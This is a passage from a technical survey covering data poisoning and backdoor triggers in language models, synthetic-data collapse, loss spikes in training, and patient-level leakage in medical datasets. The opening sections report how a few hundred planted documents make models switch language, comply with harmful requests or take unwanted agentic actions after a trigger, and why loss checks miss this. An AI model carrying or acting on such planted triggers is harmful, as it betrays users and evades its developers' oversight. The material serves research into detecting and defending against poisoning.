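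| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of planted tokens (250 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share is about 22 times smaller in the last row than in the first, but the effect was similar and appeared at a similar stage of training.

Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the greater amount of clean text in these runs. The runs with half and double the text kept the model size fixed, but they covered only a fourfold range. Souly and colleagues therefore resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data in which a trigger was followed by a change of language. They varied the planted share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model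 had seen. Packing many of them into one batch made each less effective, possibly because the model then took fewer training steps on them.

Planted examples were tested more widely in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It took between 50 and 90 planted examples to make GPT-3.5-turbo change language after the trigger with an 80% success rate, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In a separate test, planted examples made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests after a trigger. A formula fitted to those results implies that 80% success takes about 30 planted examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000.

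The number of documents needed depends on how the model is trained. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by a factor of 16, the number needed on GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 20 to 90. In Pythia, the behaviour faded slowly during further pretraining on clean data, and fine-tuning on examples that contradicted it reduced the success rate to almost zero.

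Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether planted behaviour survives the later training that prepares a model to operate a computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted. After further training on clean data, each model had 32 attempts at every prompt with a trigger. The models took the unwanted action at least once on 13%, 52% and 93% of these prompts, from smallest to largest. The larger models were therefore more susceptible to the same number and share of planted documents.

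With a different trigger, the largest model's figure was 20% in one run at the same share, but only 1.4% in a run with 2,500 planted documents, ten times as many as in the 2025 experiment. So 250 documents is not a general threshold, although it was enough in that experiment for a simple behaviour measured straight after pretraining.

### Why the count can matter more than the share

The theoretical limits above apply to a mean or to the coefficients of a regression. A language model instead predicts the next token in many different contexts, and the foreign share differs between them. Let f(x) be the frequency of context x in ordinary text and q(x) its frequency in foreign text. Among the training examples with context x, the foreign share is

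w(x) = εq(x) / [(1−ε)f(x) + εq(x)]

If the context x is equally common in ordinary text and the planted documents, w(x) = ε. If it never occurs in ordinary text, then f(x) = 0 and w(x) = 1, however small ε is. The planted documents are then the only evidence about what follows the trigger. A flexible model can fit them without changing its predictions in other contexts, so its average error on ordinary text can stay very small.

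The two-parameter regression y = β₀ + β₁z, where z is 1 for m foreign examples and 0 for the ordinary ones, works the same way. As in the microcredit regression, β₀ is the average of the group with z = 0, here the ordinary examples, so the foreign ones don't affect it. The standard error of the foreign average is σ/√m, which does not depend on the number of ordinary examples. Without z, the model has only β₀, and the foreign examples shift it in proportion to their share of the data.

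If this explains the experiment, a model should behave normally when the trigger is absent, and Pythia did. Its scores on eight standard tests changed by at most one percentage point, and it did not switch language on ordinary prompts. It sometimes switched after phrases that resembled the trigger, but further training on clean data largely corrected this. Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models also scored almost the same on ordinary tests, averaging 58.5% with planted text and 58.3% without it.

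The explanation also predicts that the share of foreign text should matter when it appears in the same contexts as ordinary text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested planted text that favoured one company over a competitor and contained no trigger. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The shift in preference grew with the planted share, but at a given share it was roughly the same for all model sizes, even though the largest model was trained on 20 times as many planted tokens as the smallest. The number of planted tokens alone therefore does not explain the result.

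This comparison has the same weakness as the first one by Souly and colleagues, because model size and the amount of text changed together. The two 2026 studies also differ on how the effect after later training varied with model size. Graf and colleagues found that instruction tuning left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model but less than 15% in a model with 709 million parameters, whereas Hu and colleagues found the strongest effect in their largest model.

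Foreign text with a trigger can still affect ordinary predictions if there is enough of it. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) used larger shares of foreign text than the other experiments, in models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of the foreign share, ε, with an exponent that varied with model size and training time. The damage becomes very small at low shares.

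Halder and colleagues also analyse a regression on heavy-tailed data, in which foreign examples do harm in two ways. The foreign examples badly distort a few parameters if few clean examples bear on each parameter, and slightly distort all of them if many do. For a tail index of 2, and with the best limit on extreme values, the error grows as √ε in the first case and as ε in the second, where ε is the foreign share. Cutting that share by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the error by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. The trigger resembles an extreme version of the first case, since no clean examples bear on it, but applying the theory to language models requires further assumptions.

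### Model-written text without an attacker

Text written by language models now reaches training sets without anyone intending harm. It has no trigger and covers the same subjects as human text, so its share should matter in most contexts. Suppose the model-written examples are wrong by an amount b on average. As with the Fahrenheit readings, this shifts an estimate from the mixture by εb. With σ = 1, b = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the squared error is about

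1/n + 0.005²

The two terms are equal at 40,000 examples, and collecting many more brings little improvement.

Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024). In their regression setting, if as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic, larger training sets can stop improving performance. The scaling curve would then level off earlier than with clean data.

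The result depends on the synthetic data having a persistent error. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that the error can stay bounded when successive models train on one another's output, as long as the original human data remain in the training set. Their argument also works for a simple mean. The first model estimates it from n human values, with variance σ²/n, and generates n new values around its estimate. If each later model trains only on its predecessor's values, every generation adds another σ²/n, so the tenth model's estimate has a variance of 10σ²/n. If each model instead trains on all the values so far, the new error in generation k has a weight of only 1/k, and the variance is

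(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) < 1.65σ²/n

By the tenth generation, only a tenth of the data are human, but the estimate is still nearly as good as the first.

Developers can also select the synthetic text they use. Feiyang Kang and colleagues reported in 2025 that, with a large data budget, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds natural text could reach the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on natural text alone. But rephrasing starts from human documents, so this is weak evidence about the unselected model output that a web crawl collects.

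Fluent model-written text is also hard to measure. Fujisawa and colleagues' estimate of ε relies on foreign examples standing out, so it could be close to zero for this kind of text.

### Which checks detect foreign documents

A few hundred planted documents barely change average held-out loss. In the 13-billion-parameter case, a sample of 10 million tokens from the training mixture would contain about 16 planted tokens. Even if the loss on each of them changed by 10, the average would change by only 0.000016. A clean test set doesn't contain the trigger.

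Retraining without one source measures that source's effect directly, provided that the analyst tests the affected behaviour. Each run of the 13-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations, and the analyst needs several seeds to separate the effect from ordinary variation between runs. Training a smaller model on fewer tokens takes less compute but can miss the effect if the tokens are sampled at random. A random 12 billion of the 260 billion tokens would include only about 12 of the 250 planted documents, and even 100 were too few in the experiment. A small trial should therefore keep the whole suspect source and sample only from the others.

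Leaving out one source at a time can also fail if the foreign documents are scattered across sources. Suppose ten sources contain 50 planted documents each. Removing any one source leaves 450, probably enough to preserve the behaviour, so every source looks harmless. Single deletions in regression can fail because of the same masking. Scattered documents are a realistic concern because Graf and colleagues estimate that text planted in public comments could reach about 0.13% of the documents in a filtered web crawl.

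A small group of foreign documents is easier to find when each source is tested separately. To double the variance in one direction, documents that make up a share ε of the data must lie about 1/√ε standard deviations from the mean. That is 790 standard deviations for a share of 0.00016%, but only 20 if the same documents make up 0.25% of one source. Running a trained model over text takes roughly a third of the computation needed to train on it, so testing every source this way takes much less computation than retraining the model for each one. But rare languages and file formats can cause false alarms, and a few unusual documents can still have little effect on a source's average loss.

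Training-data attribution starts from an output and looks for the documents responsible. One common method extends the influence calculation used for the Chatbot Arena votes. It estimates the change in the output's loss after removing document i as

gᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

Here g and gᵢ are the gradients of the loss on the output and on the document, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. For a model with 13 billion parameters, H has 1.7 × 10²⁰ entries, so the calculation requires strong approximations. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used such approximations on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

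The accuracy of attribution on large models is hard to check because the direct test is to remove the documents and retrain the model. Tyler Chang and colleagues tested a related method in 2024 on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens. A standard word-matching search was better than this method at finding documents that stated a given fact, but those documents are not necessarily the ones that most influenced the model's answer. Attribution also has to start from a suspicious output, which an analyst who doesn't know the trigger may never see.

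## Unusual batches and loss spikes in language-model training

A few hundred planted documents can change a language model's behaviour while barely affecting its average loss. In a loss spike, by contrast, the training loss jumps within a few steps, and the model often recovers with no obvious lasting change. The evidence indicates that an unusual batch can set off a spike, but mainly in a run that the optimiser, the model's design or low-precision arithmetic has already made unstable. Developers have long suspected that unusual text plays a larger role, and they usually respond to a spike by returning to a saved copy of the model and skipping the text that came just before the jump.

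### One extreme gradient in Adam

At each training step, the computer calculates the gradient of the loss on a batch of text (hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of tokens). The gradient lists, for each parameter, how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. The optimiser then moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, measures the gradient's overall size. An unusual batch often has a large gradient norm.

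Most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that smooths the gradients over time. As Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set out in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, it keeps two running averages for each parameter:

m = β₁ × (previous m) + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × (previous v) + (1 − β₂) × g²

Here g is the parameter's entry in the current gradient. Adam changes the parameter by −η·m/√v, where η is the learning rate. (The full formula also corrects the first few steps and adds a tiny constant to √v.) The defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so m mainly reflects about the last ten steps and v about the last thousand.

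Suppose a parameter's gradients are +1 and −1 equally often, so that m stays near 0 and v near 1. Then one batch produces a gradient of 100. The table shows how that gradient affects both averages, ignoring the small contribution of ordinary gradients to m.

| Steps after the extreme gradient | m | √v | Movement it causes, in units of η | Size of an ordinary step, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
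| 0 | 10 | 3.32 | 3.02 | 30% |
| 1 | 9 | 3.31 | 2.71 | 30% |
| 10 | 3.49 | 3.30 | 1.06 | 30% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 3.24 | 0.02 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2.16 | 0 | 46% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 1.22 | 0 | 82% |

The extreme gradient moves the parameter by a total of about 30η, and nine tenths of that movement comes in the steps after that batch. Its effect on v lasts much longer, and a thousand steps later ordinary batches still move the parameter less than half as far as they did before the extreme gradient. In *SPAM*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) simulated a similar case with random gradients, in which m took about 50 steps to recover and v took more than 200.

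Many language-model developers set β₂ to 0.95 instead. In the example, √v then jumps to 22.4, which limits the total movement to about 6η. v is back to normal after about 200 steps.

How extreme a gradient is depends on v. If a parameter's recent gradients have been around 0.01, then √v is about 0.01, and a gradient of 1 has the same effect as the gradient of 100 in the table. A batch can therefore act as an outlier because its text is unusual or because v has become very small.

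### Skipping and replaying batches

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters and of Adam's averages. Developers can resume from it with the same or different text, which lets them test the data and the state of the model separately.

The classic case is PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that Google trained in 2022. Its loss spiked roughly 20 times. Each time, the developers went back to an earlier checkpoint and skipped several hundred batches, which got the run past that point (Kumar, Owen et al., *ZClip*, 2025). When they trained on the suspect batches from a different checkpoint, the spikes did not reappear. They concluded that a spike occurs only when a particular batch coincides with a particular state of the model and optimiser.

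*K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes what happened when a training run repeated the same batches from the same saved state. The paper covers the training of six open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. Near step 199,555, the largest model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed ten times from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Six of these attempts reached step 199,538, and five of the six spiked there or within the next four steps. After engineers went back to step 196,000, the run passed the same point without a spike.

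The repeated failures do not prove that the text at step 199,538 was unusual, because repeating nearly the same calculation should give nearly the same result. The comparison with PaLM is more informative, because changing either the text or the starting state was enough to avoid the spike there, so neither caused it alone. In the K2-Horizon run, the loss spiked again near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. Resuming from step 200,500 failed more than forty times before the run got through by restarting from step 200,000. Spikes this close together suggest that the run was in a fragile state for hundreds of steps.

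Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, tested batch skipping under controlled conditions in a model with 162 million parameters. They skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average and restored an earlier optimiser state. This only delayed the spikes by a few steps.

### Filtering and masking text

Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, examined the batches at which earlier training runs had spiked and found many documents with long repetitions. To reduce spikes in OLMo 2, they removed every document in which the same n-gram (here a run of up to 13 tokens) appeared at least 32 times in a row. They also masked such repetitions during training, so the model's errors on them did not count towards the loss. In a comparison of two runs, masking eliminated many but not all spikes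 in the gradient norm, and it did not affect the norm's slow growth over the run.

A repetitive document could have an unusually large effect on training because its tokens may push the parameters in similar directions. The combined push from 4,096 equally strong tokens is about √4,096 = 64 times as strong as one token's push if the directions are unrelated, because most of the pushes cancel, but 4,096 times as strong if the directions are all the same. However, a model that has learned to continue a repetition makes few errors on it, so each push is tiny. The effect of a repetitive document should therefore vary with the model and the stage of training.

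That would fit the irregular pattern that Walsh and colleagues found. The same sequence could coincide with a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one, or under one ordering of the data but not after reshuffling. It could also appear in other batches without any spike. (Duplicating whole documents is a separate problem, which mainly affects the quality of the finished model.)

Cleaner data also seem to help. Huang and colleagues found fewer extreme gradients when they trained small models on SlimPajama, a collection of higher-quality text, than when they trained them on the web collection C4, though extreme gradients occurred with both.

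Chen and colleagues found that masking individual tokens, as few as 0.2% of them, removed the major spikes, but the model then learned more slowly. During a spike, a few tokens had losses above 100. The model chooses among 50,260 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a loss of log(50,260) = 10.8. A loss of 100 means that the model gave the correct token a probability close to zero. Such losses can dominate the average. For example, if 0.2% of tokens have a loss of 500, they add 1 to the average loss.

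The text behind these losses could be ordinary. At the peak of one spike, the worst prediction on held-out text came in a passage about a war commemoration, where the model had to follow "Command" with "ery" to make "Commandery". It strongly favoured "ible" instead, which gave a loss of 610. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss for the same target fell to 12.7. A filter could not have singled out this passage in advance, because nothing in the text marks it as an outlier.

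### Identical batches and different seeds

If the text alone caused spikes, two models that read the same batches in the same order would spike together. The K2-Horizon project had two such pairs. Its models with 3.7 and 36 billion parameters saw identical batches at every step, as did those with 7 and 32 billion. The team measured how far each loss lay above its recent level:

z = (loss − rolling median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

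MAD is the median distance of recent losses from the rolling median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. A spike begins when z exceeds 5.

Using medians prevents one spike from hiding the next, as it can when the detection rule uses an average and a standard deviation. Suppose the last 1,000 losses have a standard deviation of 0.01. If one of them were higher by 1, the standard deviation would be 0.033. The threshold for flagging losses seven standard deviations above the average then rises from 0.07 above the average to 0.23.

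| Models that saw identical batches | Spikes in the smaller model | Spikes in the larger model | Spikes in the smaller model without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 and 36 billion parameters | 225 | 30 | At least 195 (87%) |
| 7 and 32 billion parameters | 403 | 100 | At least 303 (75%) |

The last column is calculated from the counts, assuming each spike matches at most one in the other model. At least three quarters of the smaller models' spikes therefore occurred on batches where the larger model had no spike. The counts are not enough to determine how many of the rest coincided, but the team has released the training logs needed to check.

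The models in each pair also differ in more than size. The 36-billion-parameter model has a different architecture from its partner, and the 7-billion-parameter model was trained at twice its partner's learning rate. These differences may explain why the larger models spiked less here, whereas Walsh and colleagues found more frequent spikes in larger models.

The timing of the spikes also suggests that the learning rate contributes to them. If unusual documents were spread evenly through the data and caused spikes on their own, about 40% of spikes would occur in the first 40% of a run. In the smallest K2-Horizon model, whose learning rate fell during training, 91% did. In the runs with a constant learning rate, between 43% and 67% did. The smallest model also used a different tokeniser and less data, so this comparison is only suggestive.

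Two runs of Chen and colleagues' 162-million-parameter model differed only in the random seed, but only one had loss spikes. In the PolyPythias project (2025), Oskar van der Wal and colleagues compared 50 runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly very consistent across seeds, but a few runs were outliers, so the same collection of documents can produce both typical and unstable runs. It is unclear whether the initial weights or the order of the data caused the outliers, because the seeds changed both.

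For the largest K2-Horizon model, a large gradient norm was a clear warning of a loss spike only in the last ten steps before it. In the first phase of training, each one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the norm over those steps was associated with 1.9 times the odds of a spike. This is little help in practice because spikes were rare. The final version of that phase had 83 in 210,000 steps, or about one in 2,500. Even with the logarithm of the norm two standard deviations above normal, the risk would be only about one in 700 per step. The team adds that the rise in the norm may be part of the spike itself.

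### Causes inside the training process

Bai and colleagues produced spikes without training data by using Adam to minimise θ²/2. On a curve with curvature λ, plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ at each step, so the distance grows if ηλ is above 2. In Adam, η/√v takes the place of η, where v is a running average of squared gradients, and with β₁ = 0.9 the limit rises to 2 × 1.9/0.1 = 38. As θ approaches the minimum, its gradients shrink, so v shrinks and η/√v grows. Once η/√v passes 38/λ, each step overshoots by more than the last. The growing gradients raise v, which lowers η/√v, but v averages over so many steps that it rises too late to prevent a spike. The curvature of θ²/2 is 1, and in their simulations the spikes began when η/√v reached about 38. They found the same mechanism in larger networks, including language models, and lowering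 β₂ reduced the spikes.

Spikes can also occur without Adam. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a model with two parameters and a single training target. Training starts where the loss curves too sharply for the learning rate, so the loss rises tenfold within two steps before the parameters settle in a flatter region. It is still unknown whether spikes in large pretraining runs arise this way.

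Another cause is a shared drift in the logits, the scores that the model's last layer gives to each possible next token. Predictions depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 600 to all of them changes nothing in exact arithmetic. Adam tends to produce this drift. The gradient's components for the different tokens add up to zero, but Adam divides them by different values of √v, so they no longer cancel.

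The drift matters because most large training runs calculate in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 4 between 512 and 1,024. If two logits of 3 and 1 drifted up by 600, to 603 and 601, bfloat16 would round them to 604 and 600. The model would then make the first token e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely as the second, instead of e² ≈ 7 times.

Chen and colleagues tested this explanation on models with 28 million parameters, trained on about 570 tokens per parameter. Runs that stored and computed the last layer in 16 bits failed first. Runs with the usual mixture of 16 and 32 bits failed later, and runs with a 32-bit last layer stayed stable with all five seeds. These failures were slow and permanent, unlike the brief spikes in the masking experiment. The brief spikes disappeared in all five matched pairs of runs when the researchers added adjustable scale factors to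 the layers that normalize the model's internal signals.

The choice of initial weights also affects loss spikes. In a test that Walsh and colleagues designed to provoke spikes quickly, a new initialization method removed them and cut the share of steps with an extreme gradient norm from 0.40% to 0.03%.

The evidence therefore supports only a weaker form of the data explanation, in which the text affects when a run spikes and some kinds of text, such as long repetitions, make spikes more likely. In experiments, changing the initial weights or the model's design could eliminate spikes, whereas filtering and masking repetitions only made them rarer. The main reservation is that the experiments that isolate a cause used small models. Chen and colleagues also provoked instability with unusually high learning rates, which they acknowledge may not reproduce what happens in large runs.

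### Clipping and other remedies

Gradient clipping is the standard protection against an extreme batch. If the gradient norm exceeds a threshold c, the optimiser uses

g × c / (gradient norm)

in place of g. Like the Huber loss, this limits an outlier's pull without discarding it, but it applies to the whole batch, so the ordinary text in the batch loses influence as well. The threshold is often 1, as it was for K2-Horizon. In the largest model, clipping took effect on 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second, yet the spikes continued.

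One weakness is that typical norms fall during training. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a run whose average norm drops from 0.8 to 0.2. A threshold of 1 would then let through a norm of 0.9, which is 4.5 times the average. Their method, ZClip, instead keeps a running average μ and standard deviation σ of the norm. If a norm lies z standard deviations above μ, and z is more than 2.5, ZClip reduces it to

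μ + (2.5²/z) × σ

If gradient norms have a mean μ of 0.2 and a standard deviation σ of 0.05, a norm of 0.9 has a z-score of 14, and ZClip reduces it to 0.22. Among the batches it clips, those with the largest original norms end up closest to the mean. ZClip also updates μ and σ with the reduced norm, so that one outlier doesn't loosen the limit for the next.

One study compared four methods on a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens. AutoClip, an older adaptive method, sets its clipping threshold at a chosen percentile of all previous gradient norms.

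| Method | Loss spikes | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 12 | 2.90 |
| Fixed threshold of 1 | 6 | 2.33 |
| AutoClip | 0 | 2.20 |
| ZClip | 0 | 2.18 |

These runs used a fairly high learning rate of 0.001. At 0.0005, the best rate for the fixed threshold, the training losses were much closer, at 2.27 with the fixed threshold and 2.24 with ZClip. At 0.003, ZClip reached 2.14 while the fixed threshold failed, and at 0.005 both failed. Adaptive clipping thus mainly allows faster training, and it cannot prevent a run from failing when gradients are persistently large.

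Huang and colleagues' optimiser, SPAM, also limits Adam's memory of past gradients by resetting its running averages, m and v, to zero every 500 steps. After each reset, it raises the learning rate gradually over 150 steps. Between resets, it limits any single entry of the gradient that is more than about 70 times its usual size. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the final perplexity was 16.13 with plain Adam, 15.22 with fixed clipping and 14.66 with SPAM. The difference between fixed clipping and SPAM is about 0.04 in loss. Resetting more often made the results worse, because Adam's averages also hold useful information.

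Training systems can also reject outliers before they reach the shared model. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on Ant Group's Ling models, describes a method in which groups of processors train separately for a while and then combine their changes to the model. The system leaves out any group whose change is abnormal, gives less weight to groups with large changes, and clips the combined change. The Ling team uses this method to suppress loss spikes that it attributes to the diversity of its data.

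Skipping batches is still useful for getting a run past a particular point, although it doesn't fix the underlying instability. Developers can put the skipped text back later in training, and PaLM's replay suggests that most of it would then do no harm.

Some spikes need no remedy. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a model of text and biological molecules, compares the model's loss on held-out data before and after each prominent spike and finds no meaningful difference. It suggests that batches with unusual mixtures of data caused the spikes, but does not test this. However, according to Kumar and colleagues, dealing with spikes added 30 days to the training of an earlier 65-billion-parameter K2 model.

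## Several records per patient in medical models

Medical datasets often contain many records from the same patient, which can be a problem even if every record looks ordinary. For example, researchers might cut a five-minute brain recording into 150 short segments and treat each one as a training example. If a random split puts segments from one patient into both the training set and the test set, a model can score well by recognising the patient. In one experiment, a network that seemed to detect Alzheimer's disease with 99.8% accuracy was right only 53% of the time on new patients, when guessing would give 50%.

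### Recognising the patient instead of the disease

In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) explain the problem with four imaginary people whose walking speeds never change. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A rule that classifies slow walkers as ill is wrong for the healthy person at 0.4 and the patient at 0.6, so it is right for two of the four.

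If each person supplies ten records and a record-wise split, which ignores whose records they are, holds out one of them, the training set still contains that person's other nine records, with the same speed and the correct diagnosis. A flexible model can learn that 0.4 means healthy and 0.6 means ill and score 100%, but this doesn't help to diagnose a fifth person who walks at 0.5. A patient-wise split prevents this inflated score by keeping all of a patient's records in either the training set or the test set.

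Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, devised a test for this kind of learning:

1. Shuffle the diagnoses among the patients, giving all of a patient's records the same new label.
2. Split the records at random, train the model and measure its AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random record labelled ill than to one labelled healthy, and guessing gives 0.5.
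3. Repeat many times (they used 1,000 shuffles) and compare the results with the AUC for the real diagnoses.

The shuffled labels have nothing to do with the disease, so an AUC that stays well above 0.5 must come from recognising individual people. With phone voice recordings from 11 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 without it, the AUCs for shuffled labels centred on 0.95. The real AUC fell in the middle of these, so the model had learned little or nothing about the disease. In a finger-tapping task with 22 people, the real AUC was higher than most of the shuffled ones, which suggests that the model had learned something about the disease as well. The shuffled AUCs fell as the number of people grew, because individuals are harder to tell apart in a larger group.

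### EEG models under both splits

The Alzheimer's result comes from *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024). EEG (electroencephalography) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The researchers used recordings from 49 patients with Alzheimer's dementia and 49 people who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. They cut five minutes of each recording into two-second segments and trained a published network design on them with tenfold cross-validation. For each held-out segment, the record-wise split put about 134 of the same person's other 149 segments in the training set.

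Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, made the same comparison for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and Parkinson's disease with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

| Task | People | Segments | Accuracy, record-wise | Accuracy, patient-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease (Brookshire and colleagues) | 98 | About 14,700 | 99.8% | 53.0% |
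| Epileptic seizures (Brookshire and colleagues) | 14 | About 3,800 | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| ADHD in children (Aggul) | 121 | 15,014 | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Parkinson's disease (Aggul) | 149 | 17,056 | 92.0% | 56.2% |

(The segment counts for the first two rows follow from the recording lengths. Aggul's figures are balanced accuracies, which give the ill and the healthy equal weight.)

The gap is smaller for seizures because every patient has segments with and without a seizure, so a model can't predict the label just by recognising the patient. Segments from the same seizure can still end up in both the training and test sets.

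Aggul's segments overlapped by half, so some test segments shared raw data with training segments. Such overlap probably explains only a small part of the gap between results on randomly split segments and on new patients. In *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (2026), a recurrent network's normalised error on patient recordings was 0.123 with randomly split segments, 0.139 without overlap and 0.196 on new patients, so the overlap accounted for less than a quarter of the difference.

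Records can contain signs of the disease even when the gap is large. On the ADHD data, Aggul's best neural network reached 73.2% on unseen children when it combined all of a child's segments into one prediction. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, which uses the same public dataset, gives 72.7% for a small network. The inflation can also be small. For leukaemia images, *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) gives an AUC of 0.920 with a random split and 0.880 with a patient-wise split. Those models used fixed image features, which may have limited what they could learn about individual patients.

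Misleading clues can remain even when the data are split by patient. In the Alzheimer's experiment, the comparison group was ten years younger on average, so even a high score on a patient-wise split might have reflected age rather than disease.

### How common the error is

Brookshire and colleagues also surveyed 63 papers that used deep learning on EEG to identify a disorder. Only 17 (27%) clearly kept all of each patient's data in either the training set or the test set. Another 39 split the data by segment, three used both methods and four were unclear. The survey may overstate the problem a little, because it included models built for a single patient and counted papers as splitting by segment if they described segments but did not mention a patient-wise split.

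Saeb and colleagues excluded such personal models from their review of 62 papers on phones and wearable sensors. They found record-wise splits in 28 (45%). The median reported error was 5.6% in papers with record-wise splits and 13.0% in the rest. The papers studied different diseases, so the split may not account for the whole difference in error. The two groups of papers received similar numbers of citations.

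### Error bars in a regression with eight patients

Clustering also makes the error bars on a model's parameters too narrow, whether or not anyone tests its predictions. Suppose a study measures a blood marker ten times in each of eight patients and fits

marker = β₀ + β₁ × disease + error

where disease is 1 for the four ill patients and 0 for the four healthy ones. The ill patients' averages are 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the healthy patients' averages are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Half of each patient's measurements are 1 above that patient's average and half are 1 below. As in the microcredit regression, β₁ is the difference between the group averages, 7 − 5 = 2.

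The ordinary standard error treats the 80 measurements as independent. With a residual variance of 6.15, it is √(6.15/40 + 6.15/40) = 0.55, and β₁ looks highly significant.

A cluster-robust standard error adds up the residuals within each patient before squaring them. In matrix form, the variance of the parameters is

(XᵀX)⁻¹ [Σ (X_gᵀe_g)(X_gᵀe_g)ᵀ] (XᵀX)⁻¹

where X_g and e_g are the inputs and residuals of patient g, and the sum runs over the patients. If a patient's residuals are independent, they mostly cancel. If the patient is always above the fitted value, they accumulate. The four ill patients have residual totals of −30, −10, 10 and 30, so their group contributes (900 + 100 + 100 + 900)/40² = 1.25 to the variance of β₁. The healthy group contributes the same, and the standard error is √2.5 = 1.58.

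| Method | Standard error of β₁ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.55 | 0.9 to 3.1 |
| Cluster-robust | 1.58 | −1.1 to 5.1 |
| Comparison of the eight patient averages | 1.83 | −2.5 to 6.5 |

The estimate is 2 in every row, but the evidence for a difference disappears once the analysis accounts for clustering, because clustering reduces the effective sample size below 80.

Clustering can inflate test scores and make standard errors too small, and the two effects need separate remedies. With 400 patients in each group, this two-parameter model would gain almost nothing from having seen a patient before, so a record-wise test score would be nearly fair, but the ordinary standard error would still be about three times too small. A patient-wise test score can also have error bars that are too narrow. Aggul's best score on the ADHD data, pooled over all the children, has a 95% interval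 of 65.6% to 80.4%. Treating the 15,014 segments as independent would have given an interval of less than one percentage point on either side.

### Splitting and resampling whole patients

Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, give a general rule for choosing a split: the test data should resemble the new observations that the model will meet. For new patients, this means group-wise cross-validation:

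1. List the patients, and make sure that nobody appears under two identifiers.
2. Divide the patients at random into, say, five groups with similar shares of ill people. Each patient's records stay together.
3. Hold out each group in turn and fit the model on the others. This includes scaling the data and choosing the inputs. Any tuning that uses a further split should also keep patients whole.
4. Combine the predictions for each held-out patient, for example by averaging them, and score the result once per patient.

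A model that will be used in new hospitals needs a stricter test, because scanners, procedures and patients differ between hospitals. Leave-one-hospital-out validation holds out each hospital in turn and trains the model on the others. The analyst should report every hospital's score, since a good average can hide poor performance at one hospital. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) notes that a split that mixes sites can be appropriate if the model will serve the same mix of sites.

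The cluster bootstrap differs from the ordinary bootstrap in resampling patients instead of records. From G patients, it draws G with replacement and takes all the records of each patient drawn, so a patient drawn twice counts as two patients. It refits the model to many such samples. The standard deviation of a parameter across the refits estimates its standard error, and the middle 95% of its values form a 95% confidence interval.

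If the fitting procedure uses cross-validation internally, both copies of a patient who is drawn twice must go into the same fold. Otherwise, the same patient's data will again appear in both training and validation. Aggul used a shorter version that resampled whole participants 2,000 times from the finished predictions without refitting the models. This accounts for chance variation in which people were tested, but not for how much the models would change with different training patients.

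### Too few patients or hospitals

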